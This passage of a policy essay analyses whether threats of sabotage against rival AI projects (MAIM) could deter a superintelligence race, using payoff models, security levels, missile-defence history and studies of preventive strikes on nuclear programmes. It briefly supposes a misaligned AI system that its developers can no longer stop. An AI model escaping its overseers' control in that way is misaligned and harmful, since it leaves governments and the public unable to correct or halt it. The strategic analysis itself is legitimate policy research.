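Missile defence is meant to stop an attack before it reaches any of these sites. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, explains why the United States has repeatedly failed to build a nationwide shield. Interceptors that meet a missile in space can't reliably distinguish warheads from decoys, so the defender has to fire at both. Interceptors that hit the rocket soon after launch avoid this problem, but they must already be close by. The satellites that carry them keep moving around the Earth, so the defender needs satellites in many orbits to have enough interceptors near any launch site at the right moment. The essay estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would require more than 1,600 interceptors. An attacker could then overwhelm the system by launching many missiles from one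 area at once.

Golden Dome is the Trump administration's plan for such a shield. The administration estimated that building it would take three years, which the essay describes as generous. A rival could use those years to build more warheads or sabotage the unfinished system. It could also turn to torpedoes, stealth bombers or smuggled bombs, which a missile shield does not stop.

A few dozen data centres are easier to defend than a country. The defender can put its interceptors close to them, and a dispersed project could survive losing some of its sites, whereas no government would accept losing a few cities. But data centres are easy to damage, and the Iranian attacks in the Gulf showed that drones can shut one down for months. Defences against long-range missiles would not stop drones launched from a nearby ship or lorry.

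Large military projects also tend to move much more slowly than AI development. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and was due to finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take ten years. A leading power could put existing air defences around its data centres fairly soon, but it could not expect to finish a new national shield before the race ended. If it tried to build one, its rival would have to worry about its own nuclear deterrent as well as the leading power's AI project.

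### Secure against thieves and open to rivals

Deterrence allows only a narrow range of security, which RAND's security levels roughly measure. A project needs at least SL3 to keep out criminals and terrorists, but SL5 would also block most of a rival state's efforts to observe and sabotage it. SL4 would be an awkward compromise. The rival could probably still get in by making the operation a top priority, but states can mount only a handful of such operations, and the rival would need separate ones to watch the project and to prepare sabotage.

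The acceptable range is likely to shrink. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If good AI models let a criminal group do what only an intelligence agency can do now, SL3 would no longer keep it out. A developer would then need stronger security against criminals, which would also shut out the rival state on which deterrence depends.

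Better security can also give the lagging power a new reason to attack. As long as China can steal the best American models, it has less reason to fear that a small American lead will become decisive, though Delaney notes that China might lack the compute to make full use of stolen models. SL5 would prevent this theft as well as sabotage, so China would have more reason to fear the American lead.

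One solution might be for a developer to secure the weights at SL5 while leaving the power supply exposed, so that a rival could stop the project but nobody could steal the model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether there could be an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". But the rival could no longer spy on the project's progress, so it would have to rely on inspectors. It would also lose the covert methods at the bottom of the escalation ladder and have to start with an overt attack.

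People who disagree about deterrence also give opposite advice about how well the United States should protect its AI projects. Delaney advises those who want deterrence to make China more aware of the dangers of a race and prepare plans for sabotage in advance, and to forgo SL5. Delaney advises those who would rather leave the United States free to race to harden data centres early, invest in distributed training, threaten severe retaliation, and reassure China that a dominant United States would not crush it. Nevo wants the United States to make a national effort to reach SL5.

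The advice to harden is much easier for a government to accept than the advice to stay open to sabotage. Theft is already a danger, whereas the benefit of staying open to sabotage depends on a balance of deterrence that may never form. Any leader would find it hard to explain why foreign spies should have access to the country's most valuable technology. But hardening undermines the reassurance that Delaney also recommends, because the lagging power would lose its means of enforcing the leading power's promises just as it was being asked to rely on them.

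### The danger of a half-built defence

A completed defence might keep the peace by making an attack pointless. But while the leading power is still building it, the lagging power knows it will soon lose its chance to attack.

The payoff model can show how much this matters. Suppose the lagging power sees no race yet but thinks there is a probability q that one will come. If the leading power's projects will stay vulnerable, the lagging power can wait for an alarm before attacking. It has an 80% chance of detecting a race in time, and an attack would then gain it 42 and lose it 20, for a net gain of 22. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 22 × q, or 17.6q. Attacking immediately is worth 42q − 20, which is better than waiting only if q is above about 82%.

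Now suppose the leading power starts building defences that will cut an attack's chance of success to 20%. Attacking will not be worthwhile once they are complete, so the lagging power gains nothing by waiting for an alarm. It does better to attack immediately whenever 42q exceeds 20, that is, when q is above about 48%. The leading power has given its rival no new evidence of a race, yet a much weaker suspicion would now justify an attack. Real sabotage usually only delays a project, so both thresholds should be higher, but the defences would still lower the level of suspicion needed.

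The pressure to attack eases as the defences start to work. If they have already reduced an attack's chance of success to 50%, q has to exceed 67% for the attack to be worthwhile. If the chance of success is below one third, an attack is never worthwhile. The most dangerous time is therefore soon after the lagging power learns of the programme, when the defences don't yet protect anything. A leading power that announces a three-year programme warns its rival years before the defences are ready.

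Hendrycks and Khoja would take hardening despite repeated sabotage as proof of hostile intent, but that is an extreme case. Intent would be harder to judge earlier, because a laboratory preparing to race would order much the same locks, shielding and staff checks as one that fears theft. Even preparing for SL5 without adopting it could alarm a rival, because a developer that had finished the slow parts would need only six more months to shut the rival out.

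### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when the Soviets were building missile defences around Moscow. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967 that the United States would respond by adding offensive weapons. Kosygin was indignant because he saw nothing wrong with defending one's own people. But effective missile defences also let a country strike first with less fear of retaliation. The United States later put several warheads on each missile, partly to make sure it could get through Soviet defences.

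Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences. It allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty kept both populations exposed, as MAD requires. The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites or impede verification through deliberate concealment.

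The negotiators paid special attention to large radars, which a national shield would need and which take years to build. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, where they would be of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior. In 1983 the United States learned from satellite images that the Soviet Union was building one deep inland, near Krasnoyarsk. American officials had years to protest before the radar could work, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty. The treaty gave each side time to respond without attacking, because it restricted the part of a defence that was slowest to build and easiest to see.

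An AI agreement could copy this approach for some defences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and a large bunker, like a radar, takes a long time to build. The approach is much less suitable for information security. Satellite images can't show whether a developer has isolated its network or improved its staff checks. A government could also hardly promise to leave its laboratories open to foreign hackers, and even the ABM Treaty, which left both countries open to retaliation, didn't require either to let the other steal its missile designs.

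President George W. Bush announced in 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it prevented the country from building defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russia was not the stated target, but it couldn't be sure that these defences would stay limited. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered torpedo and other new weapons designed to get past American defences, and described them as a response to the withdrawal. A government that hardened its AI laboratories against criminals would have just as much trouble convincing its rival that it would stop there.

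## Whether the lagging power would carry out the threat

A lagging power could detect a race and be able to disrupt it, yet still do nothing. The payoff model's baseline makes an attack look attractive partly because it sets the value of subjection at zero and the attacker's costs, including any retaliation, at only 20. Subjection may be worth more than zero to a state that can still threaten nuclear retaliation, because it has less to fear from a rival with superintelligence. But the leading power has nuclear weapons too, so an attack on its data centres could cost far more than 20.

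### Whether AI could defeat nuclear forces

In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed three ways AI might deprive a state of its second strike. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once (a "splendid first strike"), disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build defences that stop any surviving missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make any of these reliable.

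Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar is of little use under water, only low-frequency sound travels far, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. AI might detect a submarine by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that respond to steel hulls, and satellite observations of wakes on the surface. But the searching navy would need an enormous number of underwater vehicles or sensors, some in waters its rival patrols. The rival could jam them or mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay close to home, where they are easier to protect.

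AI is better suited to finding the missile launchers that Russia and China move by road. American agencies probably already collect more images and intercepted signals than their analysts can review, and a trained system could greatly reduce the area that an attacker has to search and bomb. But the defenders can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoy vehicles, and moving the real ones at night or under cloud.

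The attacker has to find every launcher at the same moment and cannot rehearse. If a country had 100 launchers and an AI system located each with 99% reliability, independently of the others, the chance of locating all of them would be about 37%. At 95% reliability, it would be below 1%. A single missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks on command networks are the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and also the hardest to assess. They might only delay retaliation. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to trigger retaliation if its leadership was dead. An attacker also can't test its malware on the real network, because the test might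 look like the start of a war. Winter-Levy also mentions an American missile defence plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

All of this assumes that the threatened state has time to respond. Winter-Levy expects dangerous windows if AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than rivals adapt. In a similar Cold War case, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s than people usually acknowledge, though never good enough for a splendid first strike. By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undo the restraint that the prospect of mutual destruction has imposed since the late 1950s.

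A lagging power might not notice such a window opening. It would see its rival building a missile shield or a network of ocean sensors years before either was ready, but it might see nothing if the rival got much better at analysing intelligence it already collected. A government in that position could lose its deterrent without knowing it, or attack because it wrongly believed it was about to lose it.

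Strategists also disagree about how much a partly successful first strike would be worth. Suppose AI let the United States destroy 90% of China's weapons before launch. Most academics think this would change little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate American cities. But American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. If Washington acted on that view, China's surviving weapons would protect it less well than most academics think. A lagging power may therefore have reason to worry long before a splendid first strike is possible.

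### What a nuclear-armed state stands to lose

A state with a technical lead has a decisive strategic advantage only if it can overcome its rival's defences, is willing to do so, and can turn military superiority into political control. Winter-Levy objects that the phrase combines all of these conditions. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban, but lost to both.

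Even countries with large economic advantages have had limited success in making nuclear-armed states comply. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousand times North Korea's wealth. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on what it cares about most. Winter-Levy argues that once both sides have nuclear weapons, the outcome of a dispute depends less on which side is stronger than on which will accept more risk. That is usually the side defending its territory or its government's survival.

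If that still held after one side built a superintelligence, the other would lose less than the payoff model assumes. It might lose markets, allies and influence over its neighbours, but it could probably keep its government and its borders. In the baseline, an attack is no longer worthwhile if life under a dominant rival is worth more than about 31 points, a little over half of the status quo's 60. A secure nuclear arsenal could plausibly raise its value above that level.

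CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* applies the same reasoning to American security. It argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, partly because American nuclear deterrence keeps the country secure. A Chinese strategist could say the same about an American superintelligence, but with less confidence, because China has fewer nuclear weapons to hide and a stronger adversary looking for them.

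Nuclear weapons can't protect a country from a rival's loss of control over its AI. A government can threaten its rival's leaders with retaliation, but not a misaligned AI system that those leaders can no longer stop. The lagging power would therefore still have this reason to carry out its threat even if its arsenal were perfectly secure. To act on it, though, its leaders would have to believe that a rival's project was likely to go wrong and that their own country's projects were not just as dangerous.

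The lagging power's motive to attack also depends on how fast AI advances. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields. Discoveries would still have to be checked and factories built. If that forecast is right, the lagging power will never face a month in which it must attack or submit. Hendrycks and his colleagues expect automated research to compress those steps, and if they are right, such a month might come. Mazarr accepts that governments could act because they believed it was coming, even if it wasn't.

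### The RAND objection

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) responded to the MAIM paper within days of its release. Its main objection, as Mazarr later restated it, is that the threat isn't credible. To stop a rival's AI development, a state would have to hit hundreds of targets in the rival's homeland, which neither the United States nor China can do without nuclear weapons. The attack would start a war with a nuclear power, based on intelligence that would probably never be good enough to justify one.

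They added that the threat might not deter a rival even if the rival believed it. A state that halts its project loses the project, which is about what it would lose in an attack. In the payoff model, this is the case where C, the damage from an attack, is zero, and the leading power races.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't directly dispute the number of targets. They argue that AI projects are vulnerable to quieter methods. A saboteur could start with hackers and insiders, who don't need to cross an ocean or get past air defences. On costs, they argue that a developer that expects escalating sabotage has to spend heavily on protection even if the sabotage never comes, and may choose a less alarming way of developing AI. They think MAIM would be useful even if it only slowed or redirected a race.

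Cyberattacks avoid much of the problem with missiles, since hackers might reach many sites through a single flaw. There may also be fewer targets than Mazarr says, since the model of strikes on compute has only several dozen. But that is still more than China could hit with conventional weapons, and cyberattacks lack some of the effect that made the threat worth fearing, since a delay of a few weeks would only inconvenience a determined leading power.

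The milder steps on the escalation ladder also depend on credible threats of more severe ones. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to demonstrate a willingness to go further. If Washington is sure that Beijing would never bomb a data centre, a minor cyberattack won't demonstrate that willingness.

However, a threat can work even if war isn't certain to follow. Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of nuclear theory, argued that a state can deter by taking steps that might get out of hand, without convincing anyone that it would deliberately choose a catastrophe. Winter-Levy similarly attributes Russia's leverage over the much richer United States to Moscow's ability to raise the risk of nuclear escalation or an accident. China could do the same by sabotaging a few laboratories and leaving Washington unsure what it would do next. For this to work, Chinese leaders would have to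 care more about stopping American dominance than American leaders cared about achieving it. They might well, but Americans would care a great deal about an attack on their own soil.

The United States also threatens retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If such warnings help protect the American power grid, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, they should also discourage China from the more serious cyberattacks that MAIM relies on, against data centres and power plants.

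Even a small risk of nuclear war could make attacking a mistake for the lagging power. In the payoff model's baseline, attacking a known race leaves it 22 points better off than doing nothing. Suppose a nuclear war would lower its payoff by a further 600 points, ten times what it loses through subjection. A 4% chance of such a war would then outweigh the gain from attacking. A quiet cyberattack might have a 30% chance of stopping the race and direct losses of only 5 points, for a net gain of 13. A risk of nuclear war above about 2% would outweigh that gain. Milder attacks are therefore easier to threaten only if they are much less likely to escalate, and nobody has good evidence about how likely either kind of attack is to escalate.

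Nuclear-armed states have sometimes suffered serious attacks at home without using nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia to strike bombers, some of them nuclear-capable, on their airfields. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. The two countries had been at war for more than three years by then, so Beijing can infer little from this case about how Washington would respond to a surprise attack in peacetime.

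Wildeford and Delaney also note that governments regard training a large model as ordinary business but firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once officials understand what superintelligence could do, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. However, attitudes to nuclear weapons changed after two cities had been destroyed, and a lagging power may have to decide before anything comparable has happened.

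### What the lagging power could do instead

The payoff model compares attacking with doing nothing, but a worried government has other options.

Theft is the most obvious alternative to an attack. It takes few resources, governments already do it, and the victim may never find out. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM counted theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft and sabotage affect the leading power differently. Suppose that stealing a model lowers the lagging power's payoff by 2 points and has a 60% chance of keeping it close enough to preserve the status quo. During a race, theft is then worth 34 points to the lagging power and an attack is worth 22, so it steals. The leading power can still expect about 76 points from racing, against 60 from holding back, so theft makes the lagging power safer without giving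 its rival enough reason to stop.

A stolen model is also less useful once progress speeds up. If automated researchers improved their successors every few weeks, the thief would need to steal repeatedly and have enough chips to run the copies and do its own research. China might manage this for a while, but Russia probably could not, because it has few chips and a weak AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

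The lagging power could try to catch up by ordinary means, or at least benefit from its rival's mistakes. Researchers at RAND argue that a country that loses the race to advanced AI might still pull ahead later if it were better at withstanding AI accidents and attacks. Such resilience would help little if the winner used its lead to stop anyone from catching up. Overtaking the leader is more plausible if the advantage from AI comes gradually and the leader's economy suffers from the failures of systems it deployed too soon.

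A state that fears for its nuclear deterrent can also strengthen it with more warheads, better decoys and faster launchers, none of which require advanced AI. Winter-Levy warns that these measures would bring an expensive arms race and more accidents, particularly if leaders gave junior officers the authority to launch. But a government would surely build decoys before it bombed data centers in Virginia.

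The lagging power could also bargain, preferably before its rival has superintelligence, when it can still offer restraint of its own or threaten to make the race harder. Afterwards it might have little to offer, and its rival would have little reason to keep a promise. The lagging power would therefore want something it could use immediately, such as inspection rights, but a government known to be afraid of using force would get a worse deal.

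Finally, the lagging power could give in. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. One reason is that, as Winter-Levy puts it, "States know what nuclear war looks like," whereas nobody knows what living under another country's superintelligence would be like, so leaders could easily persuade themselves that it would be tolerable.

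### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

China's leaders have little reason to attack unless they think superintelligence is possible and close. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to its importance as American ones. That is a sensible assumption for an American planner, but it is not evidence that Chinese leaders plan to act on it.

By contrast, Mazarr writes that most accounts of official thinking agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the contest as gradual, consider putting AI to use as important as having the best model, and expect China's open models to win influence abroad even if they are less powerful. Official policy fits this description. The headline targets in the State Council's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan were for adoption, with AI agents and other new applications to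 reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

Some Chinese executives are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. His remarks show that the idea is familiar in Chinese industry, but not that the party leadership expects the first country to build superintelligence to dominate the rest.

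A year later, the state security minister warned about the danger American AI posed to Chinese infrastructure. A government can fear better hacking tools without believing in superintelligence, and would naturally respond by improving its own cyberdefences. Public statements are also an uncertain guide to a government's intentions, because one preparing to sabotage American laboratories would have good reason to keep quiet beforehand. But Beijing cannot deter Washington with a belief it keeps secret, and it has not clearly told Washington that it regards superintelligence as a threat to its survival.

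Beliefs could change quickly after a dramatic demonstration, such as an AI system that disabled a country's air defences. Delaney allows for this kind of change in giving a 70% chance that China comes to fear losing nearly all its power. The change would have to come early enough for China to prepare an attack that could still do much damage.

### What states have done about nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tested statistically what leads states to attack a rival's nuclear programme. They collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. In related work, they studied 16 such attacks carried out between 1942 and 2007 to see whether they succeeded.

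States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign-policy interests diverged. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter them. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states will accept serious consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would be a major threat to them.

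This is encouraging for MAIM because it suggests that fear of a rival's future power can outweigh fear of its response. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and their interests plainly diverge, but an American project would belong to a democracy. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that every state that was struck before it had nuclear weapons was a non-democracy, although several democracies sought them. This pattern fits an American attack on a Chinese project better than a Chinese attack on an American one, which is the case MAIM usually depends on.

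The greater difficulty is that none of these targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann also describes cases closer to that of two great powers, and most of them ended without an attack.

| Potential attacker | Target | Nuclear-armed target? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, early 1960s | China | No | President Kennedy considered options that included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs, but the United States did not attack |
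| Soviet Union, 1969 | China | Yes | Moscow seriously considered a strike during a border crisis and held back |
| India, 1980s | Pakistan | No | Indira Gandhi approved plans for a raid that never took place |
| Iraq, 1991 | Israel | Yes | Iraq fired Scud missiles at the Dimona nuclear site during the Gulf War and missed |
| United States, 1994 | North Korea | No | A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis for a time |

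These decisions do not fit well with the statistical result. Fuhrmann says that Washington spared the Chinese and North Korean sites partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe, and that India feared condemnation abroad. The mismatch may be partly because the statistical study covers plans as well as attacks. A threatening programme can lead a government to plan a strike, and the likely consequences can then deter it from carrying out the plan.

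*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, both by Israel, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel had already fought wars against both countries. The paper judged an attack on Iran less likely than the press implied, partly because Israel and Iran had no history of direct war. Israel and Iran had exchanged missile attacks by the time Israel and the United States struck Iran in June 2025. The 2025 strikes weaken any claim that states no longer launch preventive attacks in peacetime, but the attackers again faced a weaker state without nuclear weapons.

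Their work on the results of attacks also found that those that delayed a programme came well before the danger was imminent, when international law offers the least justification. A lagging power that attacked an AI project at the most effective moment would have trouble persuading anyone, including its own officials, that it had no choice.

The nearest precedent for a state with a temporary monopoly on a revolutionary weapon is the United States in the 1940s. It had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and did not use the time to destroy the Soviet programme. Winter-Levy says American leaders doubted that the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. They also had practical reasons to hold back, since the early American stockpile was small and the CIA thought a Soviet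 bomb most likely in 1953, so the monopoly ended before Washington believed it had to decide whether to attack.

The Soviet Union's response to the American bomb is at least as informative for MAIM. The Soviet Union was the lagging power, facing a hostile state with a weapon it could not match. It had no practical means of bombing American laboratories. Its spies stole the design of the American plutonium bomb, and its first test used a close copy. It also acted as though it had not accepted American dominance, blockading the western sectors of Berlin for almost a year from 1948, when it still had no bomb of its own.

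Stalin had time to wait while the Soviet Union stole and copied the American atomic bomb, because the American lead did not grow fast enough to disarm him. A Chinese leader facing automated AI research might not have the four years that Stalin had, which is the best reason to think that Beijing would not wait as he did.

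## Whether the leading power loses by accepting deterrence

A leading power that dismisses its rival's threat will race. In the payoff model's baseline, the leading power believes the threat, so it holds back and gets 60 points, compared with 100 for dominance. Whether holding back is a loss depends on what else it could have done.

### Three comparisons

| What the leading power could do instead | Average value | Effect of holding back, worth 60 |
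|---|---|---|
| Race with nobody trying to stop it | 100 | Loses 40 |
| Race under the threat of sabotage | 45.6 | Gains 14.4 |
| Race behind defences that make an attack pointless | 100 minus the cost of the defences | Loses up to 40 |

A state whose rival is ready to attack cannot race unopposed. It loses 40 points because it has such a rival, and would lose more by ignoring the threat.

Supporters of MAIM also want the leading power to stay vulnerable to sabotage, but a government that could build defences to make the threat empty would rather do so if that meant giving up less than 40 points. Building them could provoke an attack, however, which reduces their value. A leading power that keeps racing after such an attack gets only 32 points on average. If starting work on the defences carried a 30% chance of provoking an attack, they would be worth about 20 points, half as much as without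 that risk. At about 59%, they would be worth nothing.

### What would change the answer

The leading power may value dominance at more than 100 points. If it values dominance above about 133, it races despite the threat of attack. At 150, it would expect 67.6 points from racing, and the damage from an attack would have to rise from 40 points to about 50 to deter it.

Restraint may also be worth less than 60 points, since that figure assumes that the leading power keeps its present position, and a pause might let China catch up. Racing would be better if restraint were worth less than 45.6 points, assuming that a race that ended in sabotage would leave the American lead intact. If the lead would shrink either way, a failed race would also be worth less, and the leading power should hold back unless the status quo is worth less than about 27 points.

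Worse, the lagging power could use the pause to build superintelligence first. If that left the leading power with nothing, holding back would be better than racing only if the chance of this outcome were below 24%. The leading power therefore needs a way to monitor and threaten its rival's projects as well.

The danger of losing control of AI reduces what the leading power loses by accepting deterrence. Suppose that a completed race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −300 to the leading power. An unopposed race is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60, the same as holding back, so the leading power loses nothing by holding back. Under the threat of sabotage, racing is worth only 28. The threat also becomes more credible if the catastrophe would be just as bad for the lagging power, because attacking a known race then gains it 63 points instead of 42, before subtracting the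 20 points it loses by attacking in either case.

Nobody can measure the 10% or the −300. A government that put the chance at 1% would value an unopposed race at 96 and see restraint as a sacrifice of 36. Two officials who agreed about everything else in the model could therefore disagree about deterrence because they estimated this chance differently.

### First-mover advantage and shared risk

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the balance between ambition and danger without sabotage. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. One of them is certain to build it. The first to do so gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If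 only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The result depends on whether

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

If the advantage of accelerating outweighs the risk, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would do better at the baseline pace. If the risk outweighs the advantage, they face a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

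If A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.2, the advantage of accelerating alone is 30. With c at 20, a country that accelerates alone expects 60 points, against 50 if both keep to the baseline pace, so both accelerate and get 30 each. With c at 40, accelerating alone brings only 40, so neither has a reason to accelerate first. But if one country has already accelerated, the other gets 10 by accelerating too and −20 by keeping to the baseline pace. Even a large shared risk therefore won't stop a country from accelerating if it expects its rival to do so, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly.

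In a longer version, AGI may arrive in any of a series of rounds, and until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. If they must fix their pace in advance, they can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the steady pace earns enough more than accelerating before AGI arrives. Restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. Suppose the advantage of accelerating exceeds the risk by 10 points. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the steady pace has to earn only about 1 point more per round than accelerating, but at a 50% chance it has to earn 10 more.

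The report gives both countries the same payoffs and the same chances, which doesn't describe the leading power well. Suppose the leader would come first 80% of the time at the baseline pace and 90% of the time by accelerating. Accelerating then gains it only 10 percentage points, not 30, so a much smaller risk is enough to dissuade it. A state with a comfortable lead has less reason to cut corners than one in a close race. However, slowing down is a smaller concession than MAIM demands, because the leader in this model still builds AGI.

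A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers a complete halt to building superintelligence. If neither side builds it, nothing changes. If one side does, it either wins at the other's expense or loses control of the system, which is a disaster for both. Building while the other side pauses is a mistake if the chance of disaster is above a threshold, which depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good victory is. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%, however bad it would be to lose the race. The payoff model also gives 10% when catastrophe is set at −300, because dominance is 40 better than the status quo and catastrophe is 360 worse.

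The post adds that a side with better odds of winning may prefer a race to a mutual pause when disaster is unlikely. If the leading power has an 80% chance of victory and disaster is nine times as bad as losing, it prefers the race when the chance of disaster is below about 6%. Between 6% and 10%, it would prefer that both sides stop, but would still build if the other side stopped. It would willingly keep to a pause only above 10%. The lead therefore makes an agreement harder to reach when the parties think the risk is low.

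### When sabotage is the normal policy

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China with sabotage as an option. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in a single round each side does best by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of striking first and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and each addition makes the competition worse. But cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

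The leading power gains 14.4 points from holding back only if its rival then leaves it alone. If China would sabotage American AI anyway, because it benefits from a weaker American industry, the gain is smaller. If the leading power lost more than 14.4 points to continuing sabotage, it would do better to race. So a lagging power that wants to deter the leader from racing has to limit its attacks when the leader holds back, as well as threaten attacks if it races.

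Root's result on repetition contrasts with a standard finding, cited by Abraham and colleagues, that patient players who don't know when a game will end can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish each other later. In practice, whether repetition helps depends on what happens between rounds. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive weapon in the next round can't count on punishing it afterwards.

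### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

In the models above, enough shared danger makes restraint possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion.

In its simplest case, the first state to deploy AGI takes the whole prize. The prize is worth V, deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The average payoffs are

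- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Each state prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is. But deployment has a positive value only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The paper calls the range between these two values of V the "suicide region", because in it both states race to deploy even though each expects deployment to leave it worse off.

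With a 90% chance of safety, a catastrophe loss of 300 and a deployment cost of 10, states race for any prize above about 11, but only prizes above about 44 are worth the risk. If the catastrophe loss is 600, states still race for any prize above about 11, but a prize must now exceed about 78 to be worth the risk. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region, the range of prizes that states race for even though they aren't worth the risk.

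Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state believes that its own system would be safe 90% of the time and its rival's only 80%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 300 points, this belief adds 30 points to the advantage of going first. If the loss is 600, it adds 60. The paper calls this added advantage the "saviour premium". It might explain why some of the people most worried about AI still build it.

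The algebra is correct, but it only compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first. The paper describes a race that has already begun, so it takes the rival's acceleration as given. Abraham and colleagues instead let both countries choose whether to start a race. If neither country deploys, there is no catastrophe, and D no longer cancels.

When a catastrophe means a loss of 300, a prize of 40 falls inside the suicide region. Deploying first is worth 36 − 30 − 10 = −4, and letting the rival go first is worth −30, so a state that is sure its rival will deploy does better to deploy first. If the rival will hold back, waiting is worth 0, so the state does better to wait. This holds throughout the suicide region, because deployment has a negative value for every prize in it. A larger catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which mutual restraint would be stable, if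 each side could trust the other to wait.

In this example, a state that is certain to deploy first if it tries must be at least 87% sure that its rival will hold back before waiting is justified. If the catastrophe means a loss of 600, the threshold falls to 43%. Greater danger therefore makes waiting easier to justify, but it doesn't restrain a state that is convinced its rival won't hold back.

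The threat of sabotage can partly achieve this without trust. The paper suggests making a developer post collateral, forfeited if it deploys an AGI without an independent safety certificate. This loss falls on only one side, so it doesn't cancel out. Closing the gap completely would take collateral of twice D, or 600 in the example, and the paper acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. The damage from an attack also falls specifically on the racing state. In the payoff model's baseline, the expected damage of 32 would raise the smallest prize worth racing for from 11 to about 47, even before counting the chance that the attack stops the project.

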